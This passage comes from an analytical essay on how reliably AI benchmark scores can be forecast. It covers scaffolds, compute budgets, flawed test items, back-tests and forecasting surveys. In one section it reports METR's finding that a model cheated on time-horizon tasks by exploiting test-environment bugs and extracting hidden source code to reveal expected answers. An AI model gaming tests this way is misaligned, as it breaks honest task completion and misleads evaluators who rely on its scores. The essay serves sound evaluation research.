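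OpenAI sells these features, so it had an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a large effect in its own tests of a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's same-day results for two scaffolds. With the Standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter scaffold preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows scores on a partly private set of games.

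| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores with the two scaffolds are 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher score cost less ($18,817 against $26,098). Reasoning effort changes the score little with the Provider Adapter but by up to 45 points with the Standard scaffold, where turning reasoning off gives a higher score than low effort. A forecaster who knew how much reasoning helps with one scaffold would therefore have known almost nothing about how much it helps with the other.

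ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of result. It uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI prefers tests that match how people use its products. Either kind of result can be a reasonable target for a forecast, but mixing the two is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold. The comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard scaffold alone is 55 points.

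### Computing time can change the trend

If changes in testing raised every model's score equally, a forecaster could still extrapolate the trend. But extra computing time helps newer models more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks with token budgets of different sizes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the frontier task time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (The success rate here is 80%, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.)

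Longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and only the newest models have much chance of completing those. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

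For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months with the smaller budget, they would double about every three months with the larger one. Over a year, they would grow fivefold with the smaller budget and fourteenfold with the larger. A broad measure doesn't avoid this problem, because the budget applies to every task in it.

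There is also no simple way to correct scores for the computing budget. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing time seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that repeated submissions help on most benchmarks, while the benefit of larger budgets and parallel attempts varies. AISI also notes that newer models do better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

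### When a success is cheating

Testers also have to decide which successes to count. METR (2026) found that this decision greatly changed the result when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's task time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

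| Treatment of cheating | Task time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons doubled every five months, an increase that large would take nearly two years. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a model this capable, which is why the interval is so wide.

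The task time horizon is a broad measure, but covering many tasks didn't cancel out the error from the rule for scoring cheating, because the rule affects many tasks in the same direction. The cheating rate is also hard to predict. METR believes it depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so it could change from one model or test to the next for reasons that have little to do with ability.

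METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That seems a sensible judgement about the model, but a forecaster can't use it as evidence that the trend continued, because it relies partly on the trend.

### Faulty items

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

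In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem asks for a new feature in a code-checking program, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for more than the description asked. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests check whether three have been fixed. The remaining seven had other flaws.

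These flaws affect forecasts because a sigmoid levels off at a maximum score, which Pimpale and colleagues set at 100% for this benchmark. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below the 87% they forecast for the best systems.

In practice the ceiling is less clear, because models can solve flawed problems by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also tested its own, Anthropic's and Google's models, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Predicting a model's score on this benchmark therefore involves predicting how much of the benchmark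 will be in its training data.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the items contained errors, but the 82 flawed problems OpenAI found make up 16% of the whole set, even though OpenAI examined only the harder items. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of those tasks were flawed too.

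FrontierMath had similar flaws, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that it corrected 12 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and removed seven. The update raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements. As with scaffolds, the models' rankings seem to have been more stable than their scores.

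Small sets of hard problems are especially sensitive to such details. The old version of the hardest tier had 48 private problems, so each was worth 2.1 points. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that technical failures affected eight of them when Epoch AI tested Grok 4, and that Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, and the failures could have lowered its score by up to about 17 points. Epoch AI also increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens.

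### Predicting the best attainable score

Forecasters may be able to handle differences in elicitation more easily if they predict the best score people can get from a given amount of training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with scores from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. Many of the models share a base model but differ in their later training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate the 98th percentile score at each level of compute, which only 2% of the models exceed.

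The best attainable score for a given amount of compute is estimated by fitting a sigmoid curve. The fit penalises errors unequally, counting a model above the curve 49 times as much as one the same distance below it. This pushes the curve upward until only about 2% of the models remain above it. At 10^24 FLOPs, the estimated best attainable scores range from 42% on GPQA, a set of science questions, to 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

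These best scores rise with compute much more consistently than the scores of base models, which are often lower for a larger model than for a smaller one. Base models come close to the best attainable score on tests of knowledge but are far below it on mathematics and following instructions, so their scores in those two areas poorly predict what developers can achieve with further training.

Part of this regularity is probably statistical. A percentile estimated from many models is less noisy than the score of any one base model, so it would look smoother even if further training had no effect. A high percentile also includes some luck. If many models each had a true success rate of 50% on a 500-item test, the 98th percentile of their scores would be nearly 55%. *The Capability Frontier* similarly warns about taking the highest of several noisy results. This inflation does little harm to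 a forecast if the test and the number of models stay about the same, but it makes the curve a poor estimate of what any one model can reliably do.

Mathematics is the main exception to this pattern. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on a set of hard maths problems rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better methods can therefore raise the best attainable score substantially without a larger model. However, for four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models also worked well for later ones.

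Researchers can also forecast the gain from a particular technique. Ruan and colleagues studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples that show the reasoning, on the maths problems in GSM8K. They compared it with ordinary prompting and with self-consistency, which samples five chains of reasoning and combines their answers. For each method, they fitted a separate sigmoid relating weaker models' scores to their general capability, which was measured without GSM8K.

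The curves accurately predicted how stronger models would score with each method, and were more reliable than predictions based on compute or model size. As capability rose, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grew much more than the further benefit of self-consistency. This makes e partly predictable, because a forecaster can estimate how much a known technique will help a better model. But fitting the curves requires scores from models that already use the technique, so nobody could have used them to predict the effect of chain-of-thought prompting before it was invented.

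## Back-tests: fitting earlier models and predicting later ones

Controlled training runs test whether a forecaster can predict a larger model's performance, and comparisons across published models test whether one score predicts another. To test prediction over time, researchers need back-tests on models sorted by release date. Only a few researchers have run these back-tests, and most of the tests predict only a few months ahead.

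### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six forecasting methods on 38 models released between March 2023 and September 2024. They took the scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. It covers six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) and MUSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories).

Two of the methods take one step. They fit a sigmoid directly to an input x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute:

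score = σ(ax + b)

The other four take two steps. A straight line predicts a measure of general ability, z, from the input, and a sigmoid then converts z into a benchmark score:

z = cx + d

score = σ(pz + q)

Pimpale and colleagues used either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena for z. Chatbot Arena is a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, and an Elo rating turns a model's wins and losses into a single number.

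Substituting one equation into the other gives σ(pcx + pd + q), the same kind of sigmoid as in the one-step methods, so the extra step changes only the data used to estimate the constants. The one-step methods use only frontier models, meaning those that no model with an earlier date (or less compute) beats on that benchmark. The two-step methods fit the line to frontier models but the sigmoid to all models, which gives them many more points for estimating how steeply scores rise. If the two-step methods predict better, it is because a broad measure helps to predict specific tasks.

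Pimpale and colleagues split the models by date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. This expanding window gives three tests.

They began with an easier problem, in which the forecaster already knows the later model's general ability, compute or release date and only has to predict benchmark scores from it. They built the first principal component from earlier data only and left the target benchmark out of it. The table gives the RMSE over all six benchmarks and three tests.

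| What the forecaster knows about the later model | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

We can calculate a baseline for these figures from the scores that Pimpale and colleagues published. Predicting each benchmark's average score for every model would give an error of about 10 or 11 points, depending on how the six benchmarks are combined. This baseline is slightly too good because it uses averages that nobody knew at the time. Still, it suggests that knowing a model's general ability improves predictions quite a lot, while knowing its compute helps little and its release date not at all. The spread of scores also varies a lot between benchmarks. The standard deviation is 17 points on IFEval but only about 4 on GPQA and MUSR, so an error of 6.8 points would be good on IFEval but useless on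 GPQA.

Release date is a poor predictor here because small and large models come out around the same time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct appeared about a week apart in September 2024 and scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro.

### From a date to a frontier score

The harder test includes every step of the prediction, from release date or compute to a benchmark score. For this test, Pimpale and colleagues counted errors only for frontier models, which excludes most small models.

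| Method | From compute: RMSE (points) | From release date: RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date is now the better input for both two-step methods. Predicting from release date through the first principal component, rather than directly, cuts the error by about a third, from 12.5 points to 8.2. This is some evidence that a forecaster should predict general ability first, even when the target is a specific task. But predicting from compute through Elo gives the worst result, so an intermediate measure doesn't always help. The two columns may cover different models, because a model can be on the frontier for its date without being on the frontier for its compute.

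The back-tests include very few frontier models. On MMLU-Pro, only four models in the three test groups count as frontier models by release date, so the best of six methods probably owes some of its lead to luck.

It is also unclear whether any of the methods beats a forecast of no change. Repeating the best score in each training window would have given an average error of about 6 points on the later frontier models, or about 9 if the squared errors are pooled before taking the root. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from published scores, which are rounded. The best method's error of 8.2 falls between the two. On GPQA, the frontier rose by only about 4 points over the three test groups, so there was little change to predict.

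The methods may still be useful over longer periods, because a forecast of no change gets worse the further ahead it reaches, while a good trend should keep up with progress. But some of the test windows were as short as two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. They then used the second-best method, which predicts from release date through Elo, to forecast about a year ahead. Almost all of their data also came from models that improved mainly through larger training runs, not longer reasoning.

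Some of the scores are suspect too. Qwen2-72B-Instruct got 38% on MATH Level 5, but its successor, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, got 1%. A problem with marking the newer model's answers seems much more likely than a real loss of mathematical ability, and no forecast based on ability could have predicted that problem.

### The same compute, a few months later

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports a much larger back-test. Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. They don't use the highest score, because a single unusual model can set it. For example, one version of Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%.

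Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: one ending in June 2024, and the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. If the curve still holds, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. The calibration error is the average gap between 98% and the actual share, measured separately in bands of compute.

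| Type of curve | Error in the period used for fitting (%) | Error in the next period (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all levels of compute | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| A separate score for each band of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The sigmoid predicts the next period best, with an error of 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for the baseline that ignores compute. Using a separate score for each band fits the old data slightly better but predicts the new data less well. This is a mild case of the overfitting that made the polynomial in the first section predict so badly.

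On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, coverage stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is partly because of how the test works. Coverage can't go above 100%, so a curve drawn too high for any model to reach would also be within 2 points. At 96% coverage, 4% of models would beat the curve, twice the intended share. Chance also affects the result, because only one model in a band of 50 should be above the curve, and one more or one fewer changes coverage by 2 points.

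Zhang and colleagues' second measure, the unequal penalty they used for fitting, detects curves that are too high because it still increases with every point by which a model falls short of the curve. By this measure, the sigmoid's error in the next period is about 21% lower than the baseline's. The penalty also stayed steady on the same four benchmarks, which makes the claim of stability more convincing.

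The method worked well on some benchmarks but failed on MATH Level 5 over the same few months. In the earliest test, too many of the new models beat the old MATH Level 5 curve, and the same thing happened to a lesser extent on IFEval. Most of the misses were at middle and high levels of compute.

### Why this tests time and not scale

To avoid extrapolating, Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlap. Their test therefore shows whether a given amount of compute still leads to the same best score a few months later, but not what ten times as much compute would achieve. Most people who forecast frontier models need to know both.

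Even as a test of prediction over time, the back-test is limited, because many of the new models are old ones with additional training. Versions of Llama-3-8B account for 167 models in the earliest period and 197 in the latest. Zhang and colleagues list the base models that developers used at least ten times in a period. About nine in ten of the models in the last period's list build on a base that was already listed for an earlier period. The back-test therefore mostly shows that several more months of work on the same base models did little to raise the best scores on four benchmarks. It doesn't show that frontier developers, who keep replacing their base models, will make equally steady progress.

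Zhang and colleagues also checked a later period by testing about 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard and released from April 2024 to March 2026. The curves from the leaderboard stayed above the best scores on nearly every benchmark, with the main exceptions on MATH Level 5. A year is a useful horizon in this field, but this check is one-sided. Scores could stay below the curves because the curves were accurate, because they were too high, or because the new sample contained few strong models.

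The result also depends on the benchmarks. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on GSM8K and the question-answering test TruthfulQA rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third, scores on all the benchmarks had levelled off, and more compute made little or no difference except on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Curves fitted to the first period would have predicted scores in the second poorly on several benchmarks.

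They also repeated the analysis on principal components instead of benchmarks. The top three components account for about 95% of the variation in scores. The first rises clearly with compute, while the other two are almost flat. If this holds more widely, a forecaster who knows how much compute a model will use can predict its general ability, but not whether it will be unusually good at mathematics or following instructions. This result fits the contrast between broad measures and specific tasks better than the four stable benchmarks do.

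### Extending the trend in a general score

In those tests, a forecaster had to predict scores on particular benchmarks, while Ho and colleagues tried to predict the general capability score. The straight line they extended from the start of September 2024 was slightly too low over the following year.

They chose the starting date to make the forecast difficult. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came out that month, and every model that raised the frontier after the starting date was a reasoning model. The forecast missed only slightly despite this change, which is encouraging for short-range forecasts of broad measures, although the test covers only one trend line from one starting date.

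The cutoff date may also have been less unfavourable than it seems. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in the full series and found the best-fitting break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. If that is right, the data before the cutoff already included several months of faster progress, which would have made the line a little steeper. A cutoff in March 2024 might have been a harder test.

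Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect an acceleration by simulating series in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. The method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also reported a change in 38% of simulated series that had none. The real acceleration, a factor of 1.95, was just below the factor of two that they required for a detection.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests broad measures more thoroughly. It covers the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's task time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Before comparing the curves, it chose prediction errors over the next six months as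 the main test. It then tested the curves with an expanding window, adding one observation at a time.

On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models start higher and improve about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration may not show up on this benchmark because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. It also warns that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

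The two-line result relies on hindsight. Every prediction used only earlier scores, but Epoch AI chose to split the models into two groups after seeing what happened. The earliest training window for the Epoch Capabilities Index ends in June 2024, before any reasoning models had come out, so nobody could have drawn a line for them then. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the back-test doesn't establish how fast progress is now.

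WeirdML V2 also shows that a forecast for one broad measure may not apply to another. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because software can check their answers. Epoch AI says that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) includes a similar check for METR's time horizons. It fits the trend to frontier models from before coding agents became widespread and compares the predictions with later models' horizons. The analysis omits models with a horizon above 16 hours, following its data source's rule. This avoids unreliable measurements but could remove the models that most exceed the trend.

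Back-tests give better evidence than the comparison by Ge and colleagues of METR's exponential with their own sigmoid. Their sigmoid has more adjustable constants, and they judged both curves on the same data they used to fit them. They think reusing the data was unavoidable because they had so little.

### Predicting a new model from a few of its own scores

A forecaster who already has some results for a new model can make much better predictions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two matching weights. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products to get the log odds of success, and converts the result into a score. When some of the known scores were hidden, the method predicted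 them with a median error of 4.6 points.

They then repeated this test in chronological order. For each of 27 newer models, they fitted the method only to results from before the model's release, then used five of the model's scores to predict the others. The median error was 4.83 points, hardly larger than before. The relations between benchmarks in older models therefore seem to carry over to newer ones, at least over the period the data cover.

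The median error of 4.83 points may be close to the lowest that public scores allow. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same test twice can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using a different scaffold can move it by more than 5. Their data mix developers' own reports with independent tests, so some of the 4.83 points comes from differences in testing. Half of the errors are larger than the median, which doesn't show how large the worst ones are. Median error and RMSE are also different measures, so the 4.83 figure doesn't show an improvement on Pimpale and colleagues' RMSE of 8.2.

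More importantly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, not from a date. Someone forecasting the score of next year's best model doesn't yet have five of its results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos show that specific scores are fairly predictable once a model's general ability and main leaning are known, but a forecaster would still have to predict those two numbers in advance.

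### Comparing an average with its own parts

To test whether broad measures are more predictable than specific tasks, a researcher should forecast both an average and each task in it, for the same models and from the same date. None of the back-tests described so far in this section reports that comparison.

Pimpale and colleagues come close, but they average the errors on six benchmarks instead of forecasting the average score. If forecasts are 8 points too high on one benchmark and 8 points too low on another, the average size of the errors is 8 points, but the forecast of the average score is right. Zhang and colleagues compare benchmarks with one another. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI forecast only broad measures, on scales where an error can't be read as percentage points on a benchmark.

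Gadre and colleagues compared an average with the individual tasks in it, but across amounts of compute rather than dates. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench found that aggregate performance was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not.

The comparison over time would not be hard to run, because the leaderboard that Pimpale and colleagues used has the same six benchmarks for every model. A researcher could forecast both the individual scores and their average, then divide each error by the error of a no-change forecast.

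A longer test would run into problems with the historical record. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the available data. It found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, that testing methods had changed, and that many of the repeated observations came from a few sources. A change in one source's methods can therefore shift many scores at once. In a back-test, that shift would look like a failed forecast, or like a successful one if it followed the trend.

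## Forecasts made before the result was known

People who run back-tests already know what happened. Epoch AI, for example, had seen reasoning models improve faster than other models before it gave them their own trend line. Forecasters who don't yet know the result can't choose the method, benchmark or starting date to suit it. They also have to allow for changes in testing, such as new scaffolds and corrected items, which back-testers can often remove from the data afterward.

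Advance forecasts have drawbacks too. They take a long time to check, so there are few of them, and people are more likely to publicise the ones that came true. They also need a rule, fixed at the start, for deciding which result counts.

### A fitted curve and a survey for the end of 2025

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026, using the method that had come second in their back-test. Around the same time, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared these predictions with the results. Three benchmarks appear in both sets of forecasts. One, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert baseline gets 1. For the other two, the table gives the curve's forecasts for the best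 systems.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Fitted curve | Median survey answer | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 71.7 | 87 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench (%) | 35 | 66 | 62 | 82 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve's forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. A forecast of no change would have missed by 9 and 47 points, respectively, so the curve's forecast was more useful on Cybench, despite the larger error there.

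The survey's median forecasts missed in the same directions by slightly more. Since the respondents and the sigmoid made such similar mistakes, the choice of curve was probably not the main problem. On Cybench, both may have misjudged what developers would do. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had tried to get good scores on it, and some survey respondents thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores stopped at about 81%, because the models it had tested had between them solved 87% of the problems. The faulty problems that OpenAI later found are one possible explanation.

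The RE-Bench forecast was off by 0.40, not much better than the 0.52 error from assuming no change, but the forecast and the result came from setups that are not really comparable. The forecast curve used scores from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might make their forecast too low. The result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. The model passed the expert baseline a year before their central estimate of December 2026. Their 95% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have fallen inside it.

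They also forecast that general-purpose systems with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. A fair test of these two forecasts would run a frontier model from the end of 2025 with the same simple scaffold and limits. The best published scores can't substitute for this test.

### The rest of the survey

AI Digest also asked about two other benchmarks, OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and FrontierMath, and about some effects of AI outside the laboratory.

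| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (%) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath (%) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($ billion) | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem (%) | 0.45 | 2 | 0.625 |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median answer was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The starting score came from OpenAI's own test and the final score from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower results. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

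OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the benchmark's tasks in a major July update, after people had made their forecasts. About a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

All five targets are single benchmarks, so nobody in the survey forecast a broad measure. Averaging the four benchmarks scored in percentages allows a rough comparison. The median forecasts average 62.5% and the results average 69.1%.

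| | Error of the forecasts (points) | Error of no change (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four benchmarks | 6.6 | 30.3 | 0.22 |
| Single benchmarks, on average | 10.1 | 30.3 | 0.33 |

The average was therefore easier to predict than its parts, even relative to a baseline. The back-tests lacked this comparison, but it rests on four results from one year. The advantage comes entirely from SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the four on which the forecast was too high. If that forecast had been 7 points too low instead, the two errors would have been equal.

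Respondents could also give 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time. Across the five benchmarks combined, about 81% did, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, only 58% did.

The forecast for public concern was about three times the result, the largest error in proportion. The revenue forecast was about half the result, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The true value at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew nearly fivefold over the next year, while many respondents seem to have expected it to double or triple.

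AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) The average squared gap between these probabilities and the outcomes is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that forecasting benchmark scores well doesn't guarantee forecasting their consequences well.

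The respondents were far from typical. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half predicted the benchmarks about as well as the respondents who expected it later.

### MATH in 2022, and again in 2023

Four years earlier, professional forecasters had made much worse predictions about MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The contestants predicted the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

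In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The contestants had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%. Both were far in the tails of the contestants' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately altered images.

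The size of the MATH error depends heavily on the closing date. Google's Minerva model, which scored the 50.3%, came out on the day the contest closed, and the best score before that was about 7%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The timing was bad luck, but the contestants had also given almost no probability to a jump this large and had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

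Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, which may have made the MMLU forecast look worse than it was. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good record, to forecast MATH scores without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

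One reader commented on the post that the forecasts for MATH should have been much wider. When the contestants made them, researchers had tried only a few models and methods on the test, and nearly all the scores were very low, which gave little evidence of how steeply scores would rise. The reader cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

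In July 2022, when models already scored well above zero on MATH, Steinhardt made forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, where a result equal to the median forecast would fall at the 50th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's contestants did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their forecast distribution.

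Steinhardt made the forecasts partly by listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimating how much each could add. Most of the sources listed for MATH did contribute, though Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two good forecasts are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the earlier suggestion to wait until a score rises above zero before extrapolating it.

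The contest rules also mattered because they barred calculators on MATH. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 reached 84.3% soon afterward with a tool for running code, so a forecaster who expected tools to be allowed would have had to predict a very different score.

Even an advance forecast can suffer from leakage, because insiders may know the result before it is published. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that decided the 2023 question, and one participant commented that they had stayed out of that question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

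### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems later reached.

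| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, so averaging the four forecasts would have removed little of the error. Most of the error was shared, probably because participants underestimated how fast language models in general would improve. They overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. Across the 38 questions with known answers, which covered many subjects, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their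 forecasts did better, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys regularly. In late 2025, the institute asked panelists about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. Because the forecasts were for the highest score, the result for 2026 can't now be lower than 33%.

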